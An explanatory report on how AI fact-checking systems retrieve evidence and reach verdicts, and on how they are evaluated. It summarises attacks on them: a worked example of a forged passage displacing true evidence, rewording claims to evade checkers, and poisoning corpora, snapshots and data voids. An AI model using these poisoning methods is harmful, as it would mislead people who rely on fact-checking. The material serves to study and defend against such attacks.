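# Checking factual claims against external sources, and how those sources can be poisoned

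## How an AI system checks a claim, and where its evidence can be tampered with

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a statement is true by comparing it with outside evidence. Journalists have long done this by hand, and checking one claim can take a professional several hours or days (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021, *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*). Software is much faster, but it takes its evidence from an encyclopedia, a database or a set of web pages written by other people, some of whom may want it to reach a false result.

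Most current systems rely on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. The system fetches passages relevant to the question and the model answers from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The collection it searches is the evidence corpus, the component that picks passages is the retriever, and the model that compares them with the claim is the verifier.

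### From a text to a verdict

A person or program first has to choose which claims to check. Guo and colleagues describe two tests. A claim is check-worthy if the public would want to know whether it is true, which rules out "water is wet". It is checkable if evidence is readily available, which rules out "I woke up at 7 am today" and "cubist art is beautiful", the latter because it is a matter of taste.

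Next the system splits the text into atomic claims, each stating a single fact. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity and his 1921 Nobel Prize. The program splits the sentence at "and", then replaces "He" in the second half with "Albert Einstein", because a search for what "He" received would find nothing useful. Splitting lets the system check every part of a claim. In *CLATTER* (2025), a claim counts as supported only if the evidence supports every component, so a single contradicted or unmentioned component leaves the whole claim unsupported. When a compound claim isn't split, verifiers tend to accept it on partial evidence, according to the error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026).

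Splitting also has drawbacks. *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (2026) argues that it introduces noise, skips the step, and reports better results than recent splitting methods on two benchmarks. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) keeps the step but drops an older set of splitting instructions designed for biographies, because on other kinds of text they often produced claims that couldn't be verified with any outside source.

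The remaining steps are retrieval, verdict and justification. For biographies, *Stick to What You Know* fetches the top five Wikipedia passages for each atomic claim and has a language model label the claim supported or not supported. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, write a similar process as four operations on a complex claim $C$:

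$$\{c_1,\dots,c_m\} \leftarrow \text{LLM}(C), \qquad w \leftarrow \text{Search}(C),$$
$$e \leftarrow \text{LLM}(C,\{c_1,\dots,c_m\},w), \qquad \{r,y\} \leftarrow \text{LLM}(C,\{c_1,\dots,c_m\},e).$$

The model splits the claim into $m$ sub-claims, and a search returns web text $w$. The model condenses that text into evidence $e$, which it uses to produce a justification $r$ and a verdict $y$. In this set-up, $w$ is the title and snippet of Google's top-ranked result, so whoever controls that result supplies the text on which the evidence, justification and verdict are based.

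Systems usually give one of three verdicts, which the FEVER benchmark made standard: supported, refuted, or not enough information. A system may justify its verdict by highlighting the decisive passages, laying out a logical derivation, or summarising its reasoning in prose. Guo and colleagues point out that a good justification reflects how the system reached its verdict, whether or not the verdict is correct. A system that relies on a false passage can therefore give a clear, faithful, well-cited explanation of a wrong verdict.

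### How the retriever finds evidence

Keyword retrieval (also called sparse retrieval) scores a passage by the words it shares with the claim. The simplest common scheme, TF-IDF, multiplies how often a word occurs in the passage by how rare it is in the corpus. For a claim $q$ and passage $d$, with $f_{td}$ the count of word $t$ in $d$, $N$ the number of passages and $n_t$ the number that contain $t$:

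$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q} f_{td}\,\ln\frac{N}{n_t}.$$

A word that occurs in every passage adds nothing, since $\ln 1 = 0$. BM25, the usual refinement, dampens repetition and corrects for length. The formula in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) is equivalent to

$$\text{score}_{\text{BM25}}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q} w_t\,\frac{(k_1+1)\,f_{td}}{k_1 L_d+f_{td}}, \qquad L_d=(1-b)+b\,\frac{\ell_d}{\ell_{\text{avg}}},$$

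where $w_t$ is the rarity weight of word $t$, $\ell_d$ is the passage's length, $\ell_{\text{avg}}$ the average length, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants that the designer sets. The length correction $L_d$ is 1 for a passage of average length and, as long as $b$ is above 0, larger for a longer one. Take a passage of average length and $k_1=1.2$. One occurrence of a word multiplies its rarity weight by 1, and ten occurrences multiply it by only 1.96. Stuffing a page with the same keyword buys an attacker rather little.

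Dense retrieval drops the requirement that words match. An encoder, itself a trained model, turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts on similar matters get vectors pointing in similar directions. The retriever compares directions with cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and have a similarity of 0. Real encoders use hundreds of dimensions or more. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) made the method practical by using one encoder for questions and another for passages. Its top 20 passages contained the answer more often than those of a strong BM25 system, by 9 to 19 percentage points. Designers can also combine dense retrieval with BM25, and *Where Do Fact-Checking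 Errors Arise?* (2026) cites evidence that a weighted average of the two normalised scores can rank passages better than merging the two rankings.

Either way the retriever keeps the $k$ best passages, the top-k. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, write the dense version for a claim $c$, a corpus $\mathcal{C}$ and an encoder $f$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_k(c)=\underset{s\in\mathcal{C}}{\text{arg top-}k}\ \cos(f(c),f(s)).$$

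These formulas measure whether a passage is about the same thing as the claim, not whether the passage is true, so a false statement about a bridge can score as high as a true one.

### One claim, four passages and a forgery

Suppose a text contains the sentence "The Orrin Bridge opened in 1931 and was the county's first toll bridge." Orrin is an invented town. The system splits the sentence into two atomic claims and checks the first, that the Orrin Bridge opened in 1931. Its corpus holds four genuine passages, A to D, and later a fifth written by an attacker. The similarity scores below are made up, but the keyword scores come from the TF-IDF formula, leaving out small words such as "the" and "in".

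| Passage | Similarity | Keyword score before the forgery | Keyword score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The Orrin Bridge, which opened after three years of work, carries two lanes of traffic. | 0.86 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| B. The Orrin Bridge is 210 metres long and closed for repairs in 1978. | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| C. Orrin's new river crossing took its first cars on 4 May 1931. | 0.71 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
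| D. Orrin's railway station opened in 1908. | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Forgery. The Orrin Bridge opened in 1934, not in 1931 as older guidebooks have it. | 0.93 | – | 1.94 |

With dense retrieval and $k=3$, the verifier at first receives passages A, B and C. Passage C has the date, and the verdict is "supported". After the attacker adds the forgery, the top three are the forgery, A and B. Passage C is still in the corpus, unchanged, but it now ranks fourth, so the verifier doesn't receive it. The only opening date in the retrieved passages is now 1934, so the verdict becomes "refuted".

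Keyword retrieval happens to do better here. After the attack, its top three passages are the forgery, A and C, because C contains the rare word "1931". The verifier now receives both dates and might reach either verdict. C serves as counter-evidence, which is a genuine passage that contradicts a false one retrieved with it. Raising $k$ to 4 would also bring C back under dense retrieval, until the attacker adds a second forgery similar to the first.

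Real forgeries can be subtler than this one. Qazi and colleagues took the true claim that Amazon asked the public for donations to fund sick leave for contractors and seasonal workers during the COVID-19 pandemic, and had a language model write evidence against it. The results are all fluent and on topic. One of them attributes a denial to official company statements, another cites a report by the National Employment Law Project, and a third refers to internal audits that found no such campaign.

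### What "supported" can mean

In the bridge example, the second verdict, "refuted", correctly reflected the three passages that the verifier received. But it poorly reflected the whole corpus, which still contained C, and it was wrong about the bridge. A verdict can therefore tell us whether the claim agrees with the retrieved text, whether it agrees with the source as a whole, or whether it is true. Systems normally establish only the first.

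Most approaches assume a trusted source and define veracity as what Guo and colleagues call "coherence with the evidence". For that reason, Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false". *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) states explicitly that its method takes evidence documents to be factual, which is why they have to be trustworthy.

A checker can agree with a published source and still be wrong, even when no one has tampered with the evidence. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) illustrate good retrieval with the claim that the Eiffel Tower is the tallest structure in France. They write that a robust system should find authoritative sources clarifying that buildings such as Tour First now surpass it. Tour First, an office block just outside Paris, is about 100 metres shorter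 than the Eiffel Tower. A checker that used this scientific survey as evidence would wrongly conclude that Tour First is taller.

The distinction also determines whether better retrieval would fix the problem. It helps when the source is right but the retrieved text is misleading, but if the source itself is wrong, the system will retrieve the error more reliably.

### The measures

Any test of a fact-checker needs a ground truth, the reference that the evaluation treats as correct. For retrieval this is a set of passages that annotators have marked as relevant. Recall at k is the share of that set which appears in the top-k:

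$$\text{Recall@}k=\frac{|E^*\cap \hat{E}_k|}{|E^*|},$$

with $E^*$ the marked passages and $\hat{E}_k$ the retrieved ones. If C is the one marked passage in the bridge example, recall at 3 under dense retrieval is 1 before the forgery and 0 after it.

Accuracy can overstate how well a system assigns verdicts. If 90 of 100 claims are supported and 10 are refuted, a verifier that always answers "supported" is 90% accurate. Macro-F1 reveals this failure because it is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each verdict class. A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of claims given the label that deserve it) and recall (the share of claims deserving the label that get it). This verifier scores 0.95 on "supported" and 0 on "refuted", so its macro-F1 is about 0.47.

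Attack success rate is the share of targeted claims on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Liu and colleagues list it separately from the system fail rate, which is the share of targeted claims on which an attack leads to any wrong verdict. Some researchers use "attack success rate" for something closer to the system fail rate.

The poisoning rate is the share of the corpus that the attacker wrote, which is one in five, or 20%, in the example. This rate can understate exposure. Qazi and colleagues added false sentences until they made up 7.4% of one corpus, and in the worst configuration these sentences filled 35.2% of the top-10 slots. On the open web, any one attacker's share of all pages is practically zero, but this offers little protection because a forged page competes only with the few pages on the same subject.

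Some subjects have hardly any sources to check a claim against. Golebiewski and Boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, gave the name "data void" to search terms for which the available material is scarce, absent or badly flawed. Their example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google showed tens of thousands of results, but most of the first page consisted of automatically generated weather, directory and land-price listings. They judged, without trying it, that a new website with a little search-engine optimisation could reach that first page fairly easily. On Bing, fewer than 3% of queries led users past the first page. A data void can also appear suddenly. After the shooting at a church in Sutherland Springs in November 2017, people posting false claims that the gunman belonged to Antifa influenced the first page of results within hours, before much reliable reporting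 existed.

### Where an attacker can intervene

An attacker can mislead a fact-checker without altering any source by rewording the claim. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite claims to make them harder to search for or reason about while keeping their factual content. The model tested each version on a stand-in fact-checker and revised it based on the result. Among three fact-checkers that search the web, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 53.7% on DEFAME, from 77.5% to 61.9% on HiSS and from 66.1% to 51.1% on LEMMA, with attack success rates of 31.4%, 19.5% and 18.8% respectively. The 1,642 test claims were split almost evenly between true and false, with no "not enough information" cases, so DEFAME ended up only slightly better than random guessing. Older attacks using typos and lookalike characters succeeded on between 4.3% and 12.1% of claims. One reservation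 is that the final count used looser limits on changes in meaning than the rewriting stage did, and relied on human judges to confirm that borderline rewrites still made the same claim.

All the other points of attack involve poisoning, the placing of false or misleading text where a system will retrieve it or learn from it. Most directly, an attacker can edit an encyclopedia entry or publish a page. PoisonedRAG, a well-known laboratory attack, works this way, adding a few passages for each question. An attacker can also target a linked source, a page that an encyclopedia entry or dataset points to but that its maintainers do not control. If the owner lets the domain name lapse, a buyer can put anything at the old address. A third target is the snapshot, the dated copy of a source from which many systems build their search index. Editors may remove a false sentence from the live page within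 minutes, but a copy made during those minutes will still contain it. Qazi and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others showing that, through expired domains and well-timed edits, an attacker could get malicious content into widely used datasets and Wikipedia snapshots for under $60.

Poisoned training data does its damage earlier, while the verifier is learning. Qazi and colleagues put false sentences only into the training evidence and kept the test evidence clean, but the verifier still got worse. Deleting the false sentences afterwards would not repair such a model, which would need to be retrained.

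Researchers have studied some of these points more than others. Liu and colleagues sort published attacks by target (the claim, the evidence, or both as a pair) and by the size of the edit, from single characters to whole articles. They count 53 attacks, of which 38 target claims, 13 target evidence and 2 target pairs. Existing defences address 13 of the 53, and only 2 of those 13 are attacks on evidence. Attacks on evidence can hide true passages as well as add false ones. For instance, an attacker can swap letters for lookalikes so that the retriever no longer finds the text but a person notices nothing.

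The lopsided count is a poor guide to where the danger lies. Seventeen of the 38 claim attacks come from a single benchmark of small edits such as typos, repeated words and contractions, and rewording a test claim is about the easiest experiment to run. Ou and colleagues give a more principled reason for focusing on claims. Anyone can type a claim into a fact-checker, but it is often unrealistic to assume that an attacker can control the evidence when a system searches the open web. That assumption may be more realistic where evidence is thin. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published a single page for each of 56 data voids and put questions about them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonar Pro. The pages appeared in 31% of the answers. This is a weaker result than a flipped verdict, since an answer counted even if it only listed the link, but it required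 no control over the search engines or the models.

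## Benchmark tests: how often automated fact-checkers are right

Even when nobody has tampered with the evidence, automated fact-checkers make many mistakes. Published accuracy figures range from below 40% to above 95%, and the same model can score between about 40% and 90% depending on the evidence it receives.

### Claims made from Wikipedia sentences

Most early datasets of checked claims held only a few hundred examples. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced one with 185,445. Annotators took sentences from the opening sections of popular Wikipedia pages and wrote short claims from them, each about a single fact. They then altered the claims, for example by negating them or swapping one person or place for another. Annotators who didn't know the original sentence then labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". For the first two labels, they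 also marked the sentences that justified their choice.

Thorne and colleagues tried out the dataset with a system that found pages and sentences using TF-IDF and passed them to a trained verifier. It gave the right verdict on 50.91% of the test claims, compared with about 33% for random guessing. But a right verdict can rest on irrelevant sentences. When supported and refuted verdicts also needed the correct evidence, the score dropped to 31.87%, so more than a third of the right verdicts had lacked it. After replacing parts of the system with the annotators' answers, the researchers concluded that picking the evidence sentences was the hardest step.

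Some of those failures come from the annotation. When expert annotators searched all of Wikipedia for evidence on a sample of claims, with no suggested time limit, they showed that the regular annotators had found only about 72% of it. A system gets no credit for picking a valid sentence that the annotators missed. The labels can also be surprising. For example, Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but the researchers wanted "Shakira is Canadian" labelled as not enough information because a person can hold two citizenships.

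FEVER is an easy test in one respect, because its claims began as Wikipedia sentences. Wikipedia therefore nearly always covers their subjects, though it doesn't cover everything people argue about. Researchers still use these claims, including as targets in the ADMIT poisoning attack.

### Claims that people really made

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos released AVeriTeC in 2023 to get closer to the work journalists do. Its claims come from politics and social media and were collected from fact-checking websites, while its evidence comes from web pages. Annotators recorded the evidence as questions and answers, and could choose a fourth verdict for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.

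As in FEVER's stricter score, a correct verdict counts only if the evidence is good enough. In the version that *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* uses, a program compares the system's evidence with the annotators' questions and answers. It uses METEOR, a measure from 0 to 1 of how similarly two texts are worded, and looks for the pairing of retrieved and annotated items with the highest total similarity. The resulting match $m_i$ for claim $i$ must reach 0.25:

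$$\text{AVeriTeC score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i=y_i]\cdot\mathbf{1}[m_i\geq 0.25].$$

Here $N$ is the number of claims, $y_i$ is the annotated verdict, $\hat{y}_i$ is the system's verdict, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict with a match of 0.31 earns a point, but one with a match of 0.19 earns nothing. Because METEOR compares wording, a system can lose the point by finding a good page that the annotators didn't use.

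The organisers of the 2025 AVeriTeC competition wanted systems that others could afford to run, so they allowed only models with openly available weights, a graphics card with at most 23 GB of memory, and one minute per claim. Evidence had to come from a fixed store of pages. The winner, AIC CTU, scored 0.33, but stronger systems exist outside these limits.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* reports a score of 0.536 for AIC CTU, but on its own test split, so the two figures aren't comparable. It is more useful to compare AIC CTU with the runner-up, SANCTUARY, which scored only 0.220 in the same run. SANCTUARY got more verdicts right (70.9% against 60.6%), but its evidence matched the annotators' evidence less often. Whether that makes it the worse fact-checker depends on how well METEOR recognises good evidence, and there is some reason to doubt that it does so well. The study's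 separate retrieval test gives AIC CTU a recall of under 8% on this dataset, which seems inconsistent with a score of 0.536. This may be because the questions and answers a system writes resemble the annotators' wording much more than raw web pages do.

### How much better evidence helps

The same study compared nine models, ranging from random guessing to the two AVeriTeC leaders, on four datasets: AVeriTeC, SciFact (expert-written claims checked against biomedical abstracts), ClimateFEVER (climate claims checked against Wikipedia) and ClimateCheck (social-media posts checked against 394,269 scientific abstracts). Rankings changed a lot from one dataset to another. SANCTUARY had the best macro-F1 on SciFact, at 0.70, but scored only 0.31 on ClimateCheck. The researchers had trained Longformer, a much simpler model, on ClimateCheck, and it scored 0.61 there without any evidence.

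There are two likely reasons why a model without evidence can beat one that has it. First, retrieval on ClimateCheck was very poor, since a post full of slang and hashtags shares few words with a scientific abstract. Even the best method put only 26% of the relevant abstracts in its top 20. Second, the wording of the posts helps predict the labels. A simple word-count classifier that read only the claims beat random guessing by 26.7 points of macro-F1, so a model can earn part of its score on this dataset without checking claims against evidence.

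*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* tested how much retrieval matters by replacing the retrieved passages with passages that annotators had marked. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. The study concludes that retrieval is the main bottleneck, which seems broadly right, but the experiment covered only two models, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Annotated evidence is also cleaner than anything a search engine would return, since on AVeriTeC people wrote it down while working out the verdict. The gain is therefore closer to an upper limit on what better retrieval could achieve.

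The ClimateCheck results fit the conclusion less well. Retrieved passages lowered the two Llama models' accuracy by 24.4 and 19.4 points compared with no evidence, and switching from retrieved to annotated passages raised it by only 14 and 15 points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different keyword retrievers, but it suggests that these models may have been more accurate with the claim alone than when given the right abstract. That would reflect the dataset more than retrieval.

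The study treats differences of less than about 5 points on any of these datasets as noise. Two Claude models independently reviewed 40 errors from across the datasets, and both attributed 38% of them to annotation mistakes or debatable cases.

The Llama models are fairly old, so the study also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on small samples from two of the datasets. The prompt stayed the same while the evidence changed. In another experiment, the model could either give a verdict after reading the first passages or request another search, which returned eight passages instead of three. It requested one for about a quarter of the AVeriTeC claims and just under a third of the ClimateCheck claims.

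| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC: correct out of 63 | ClimateCheck: correct out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 (81.0%) | 38 (69.1%) |
| Passages found by TF-IDF | 24 (38.1%) | 33 (60.0%) |
| The same, with a further search on request | 30 (47.6%) | 31 (56.4%) |
| Annotated evidence | 55 (87.3%) | 39 (70.9%) |

The 95% confidence intervals on 63 AVeriTeC claims are roughly 70% to 89% with no evidence, 27% to 50% with TF-IDF passages and 77% to 93% with annotated evidence. The harm from the TF-IDF passages is far too large to be chance. With annotated evidence, the model got four more claims right than with no evidence on AVeriTeC and one more on ClimateCheck, and either gain could easily be luck. An extra search helped on AVeriTeC but left the model well below its score with no evidence.

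Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% when given three passages picked by keyword overlap, which are a poor substitute for a modern search engine. The figure therefore doesn't measure its accuracy with web search. The prompt probably lowered the score too, because it asked how the claim related to the evidence. If the passages are off the subject, a model following that prompt should answer "not enough information", which is usually wrong on AVeriTeC because few claims there have that label. The study found that language models overuse this verdict when the evidence is only loosely related, but it doesn't break down Opus 4.8's answers, so this explanation is a guess. The weaker Llama models, by contrast, improved on AVeriTeC when given keyword-retrieved passages.

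The 81.0% result without evidence needs just as much caution. AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks, and Claude Opus 4.8 may well have seen many of those articles in training. Nearly 60% of the claims in AVeriTeC's training set are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would score moderately well. Neither advantage would help much with a newly invented claim.

### Finding a published verdict

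PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates political claims on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", its label for false claims that are also ridiculous. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests how well 15 models reproduce these ratings for about 6,000 claims. OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek released the models in 2024 and early 2025. The researchers gave each model the claim and the name of whoever had made it. In some runs, the model could also search the web or read summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database they had built.

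Without help, the standard models did badly, scoring a macro-F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning at length before answering made little difference. Three of the four models built to reason this way beat comparable standard models by 0.06 on average, and the fourth did worse by 0.03. The table gives macro-F1 for three models, and its last two columns show the scores with six summaries per claim.

| Model | Claim only | Web search | Summaries | Web search and summaries |
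|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The scores in the "claim only" column are low partly because PolitiFact's scale has more labels than true and false. A model that answers "False" where PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire" is marked wrong, just as if it had answered "True". DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work by Hoes and others in which GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy on PolitiFact claims once the labels were reduced to true and false.

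A model could get a high score by recognising the summary that matched the claim and copying its label. Every summary in the database ended with PolitiFact's verdict in words. The database also contained the article about each test claim, and the search put the right summary among the top three 96% of the time. An F1 of 0.90 therefore shows that a good model can use an existing fact-check, which is useful because politicians repeat themselves. It is little evidence of how well a model would judge a claim that no one has checked yet. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, failed even at copying and never scored above 0.44.

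Web search had some of the same advantage, because PolitiFact's articles are on the open web. GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers. The Gemini models almost never cited a web page, and search made them slightly worse. Web search can therefore work quite differently from one product to the next. For GPT-4o mini, adding web search to the summaries lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.81, although the summaries already contained the answer in nearly every case.

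The models could also answer "not enough information", but they used this option poorly. DeVerna and colleagues checked whether models chose it when the matching summary was missing and avoided it when the summary was there, and found that precision and recall were both low. A system built on such a database would often rate a new claim confidently when it should have declined to rate it.

### News that is too recent to remember

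One way to rule out answers from memory is to ask about events after training ended. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, did this on 14 consecutive days in February 2026. Each day they collected articles from six regional BBC News services and had Gemini 3 Flash write 25 questions per service, each with five possible answers. Six chatbots with web search then answered all 2,100 questions.

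On average, the models answered 88.1% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 95.6%, just ahead of Grok 4 at 95.0%, but it had also written the questions, so its narrow lead means little. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. When the researchers switched off web search for the US and Canadian questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. The models still got 51% to 61% right, compared with 20% for guessing, because new stories often involve people and places in their training data.

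These results are much better than those on AVeriTeC, but the task is easier. Each question asked for a specific detail from a recent article, the right answer was on the list, and the BBC is a prominent source whose stories other outlets tend to repeat. When Suzgun and colleagues tested the effect of the answer list on one day in April, accuracy was 86.9% with the list and about 70% to 71% without it, depending on which of three language models graded the answers.

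Accuracy also varied by language, with 79.3% on questions from BBC Hindi and 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. The chatbots wrote good Hindi, but they often answered from English pages that covered the same subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant mariners, while English sources gave 10% to 12%, and chatbots used the English figure. Some of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi carries more local stories, which are harder to find in any language, and all the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have pushed English pages up the results.

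Accuracy fell furthest when the question contained a mistake. The researchers added one false detail to each of 100 English questions and included "insufficient information" as a sixth option. One BBC article described the nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The altered question asked who the six survivors were, and one of the options was the article's description of the dead. Four chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones.

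This is probably the part of the study closest to fact-checking, since fact-checkers deal with statements that may be false. Claude 4.5 Sonnet pointed out the false detail in 78% of the questions but chose the right answer in only 46%. Grok 4 pointed it out in only 59% but chose the right answer in 70%, apparently because its search found the correct facts anyway. The question set was small and the researchers designed it to mislead, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would run into this.

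Most of the errors again came from retrieval. Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers from the main test by cause. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot had found no adequate source, and in 32.7% it had found a relevant page whose details differed from those in the BBC article. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. These figures are approximate, because all three models agreed on the cause in just over half of the cases.

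That 32.7% needs a caveat, because an answer can differ from the BBC's and still be true. Suzgun and colleagues mention a question about the length of the border between India and Bangladesh. The article gave 2,500 miles, but the usual figure is 4,096 km, and the two figures matched different answer options. The researchers marked answers against the article, so the option matching the usual figure counted as wrong. The bridge example had the same problem; here the BBC is the source that defines what is correct.

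The chatbots mostly didn't use the BBC's own pages. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of answers, probably in part because the BBC restricts automated access to its site. They found the same facts on other pages. That worked well enough in February 2026, but it means that a careful publisher's reporting often reaches the chatbot through somebody else's page.

### Errors with the right document in hand

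Better retrieval would not remove every error. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a test called FACTS Grounding, which gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and asks it to answer a request using only that document. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 15 models, at 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, the newer Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, and o4-mini came last at 29.3%. The answers are long, and a single unsupported statement can make a whole answer fail, so 74.2% doesn't mean that a quarter of the model's statements were wrong. Most of the researchers work at Google, whose models took the top places overall.

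Another test on the same leaderboard gives every model the same search engine and asks questions that take several steps to answer. Gemini 3 Pro got 83.8% right and Claude 4.5 Opus 73.2%. Much of this difference comes from Claude declining to answer 16.9% of the questions, compared with 4.4% for Gemini. On the questions they tried to answer, Gemini got 87.6% right and Claude 88.2%. Declining may well be better for a fact-checker that publishes its verdicts, but it lowers the overall accuracy score as much as a wrong answer does.

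Newer models haven't clearly solved the grounding problem. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard, run by the company Vectara, that measures how often models add unsupported material when they summarise a document. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did so in 6.5% to 19.2% of cases, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Gemini 4 Argon, at 12.1%, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 7.0%.

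A verifier has a narrower job than a summariser, since it only has to decide whether a document supports a given claim. The standard test is LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, with each claim paired with its source text. It scores verifiers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. A verifier that always answered "supported" would therefore score 50%. GauntletScore, a commercial system that its makers describe in the paper of the same name, scored 79.51%, about level with the previous best of 79.45%. Results for individual datasets ranged from 60% to 91%.

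GauntletScore combines three models. Two fast models check every claim, and a slower, more expensive one also checks it unless both fast models rate it, with high confidence, as supported by the document. A contradiction counts only if two models agree on it. Hobbs and Hinson fixed the system in advance and ran the test once, which makes the result more credible than most that companies publish about their own products.

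The two fast models have balanced accuracy in the high 70s. Used alone, each accepts about 89% of supported claims and rejects about 67% of unsupported ones. If an article contained 100 claims, 20 of them unsupported by its sources, either model would flag about 22 claims, 9 of them wrongly. It would also accept about 7 of the 20 unsupported claims.

Agreement between the two fast models was a much better sign that a verdict was right. Both were confident that the document supported the claim in 5,911 cases, and they were right in 98.7% of them. The other four claims in five went to the slower model. GauntletScore normally also searches the web and weighs its sources, but its makers switched this off for the test because LLM-AggreFact supplies the text. The 79.51% result therefore doesn't measure how well it chooses sources.

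## Audits of Wikipedia and Wikidata as the standard of truth

Many fact-checkers, and many of the benchmarks that score them, treat Wikipedia as the standard of truth. Wikipedia is free, enormous and easy for software to read. It also has gaps, contradicts itself in places and contains statements that its own citations don't support. Researchers have measured all of these problems, along with the errors that arise when a program looks something up. This section covers unintentional errors, not deliberate false edits or hijacked citations.

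### Looking up a claim

A program reads Wikipedia through its API, an interface for software. The program sends search terms and gets back a list of article titles with short snippets. It then requests the text of a promising article, splits it into passages and gives the most relevant ones to the verifier.

The wording of a claim can cause a search to miss relevant evidence. *How Robust Are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?* (Kim et al., 2021) rewrote claims from FEVER in everyday language, and the recall of a retriever that used Wikipedia's API fell from 90% to 72.2%. Even filler words such as "yeah" interfered with retrieval. That retriever is old, and a current language model could rephrase the claim before searching.

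FActScore, a widely used scoring method from 2023, mostly avoids the search problem by covering only biographies. It checks each atomic claim in a text about a named person against Wikipedia. If Wikipedia supports $S$ of the $T$ claims, the score is $S/T$. Its only labels are supported and not supported, so a claim that Wikipedia contradicts counts the same as one it doesn't mention.

Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project, stores facts in a form that a program can query. It has over 100 million items, such as people, towns and books. Volunteers add statements to these items, and each statement has a property and a value. To check a claim, the program matches the names in the claim to items, then queries those items in a language called SPARQL.

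Suppose the claim is that Ann Vale is the mayor of Orrin, the invented town from earlier. The program searches Wikidata for both names, picks an item for each, and asks whether the relation holds:

```
ASK { wd:ORRIN wdt:P6 wd:ANN_VALE }
```

A real query would use item numbers instead of the capitalised names. P6 is Wikidata's code for "head of government". The query returns either true or false.

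Even if Vale is the mayor, the reply could be "false" for several reasons. The search may have picked a river called Orrin, which has no mayor. It may have found the town, but no volunteer has recorded its mayor. Or the entry may still name Vale's predecessor, who left office last spring. In that case, Wikidata would also return "true" for the false claim that the predecessor is still mayor.

A different query separates some of these cases:

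```
SELECT ?mayor WHERE { wd:ORRIN wdt:P6 ?mayor }
```

This query retrieves whatever mayor Wikidata has on record. An empty result means Wikidata has no value, so the verdict should be "not enough information". A different name conflicts with the claim, though the program still has to check that it has the right Orrin and that the value is current.

Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ran this kind of check on 76 facts produced by GPT-4.1. They wanted to build expert systems, which are programs that answer questions from an explicit list of facts and rules. The facts came from lists about William Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War.

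| Result of the automatic check | Facts |
|---|---|
| Wikidata confirmed the fact | 36 |
| Wikidata seemed to contradict the fact | 26 |
| The program didn't find the fact in Wikidata | 13 |
| The program couldn't check this type of relation | 1 |

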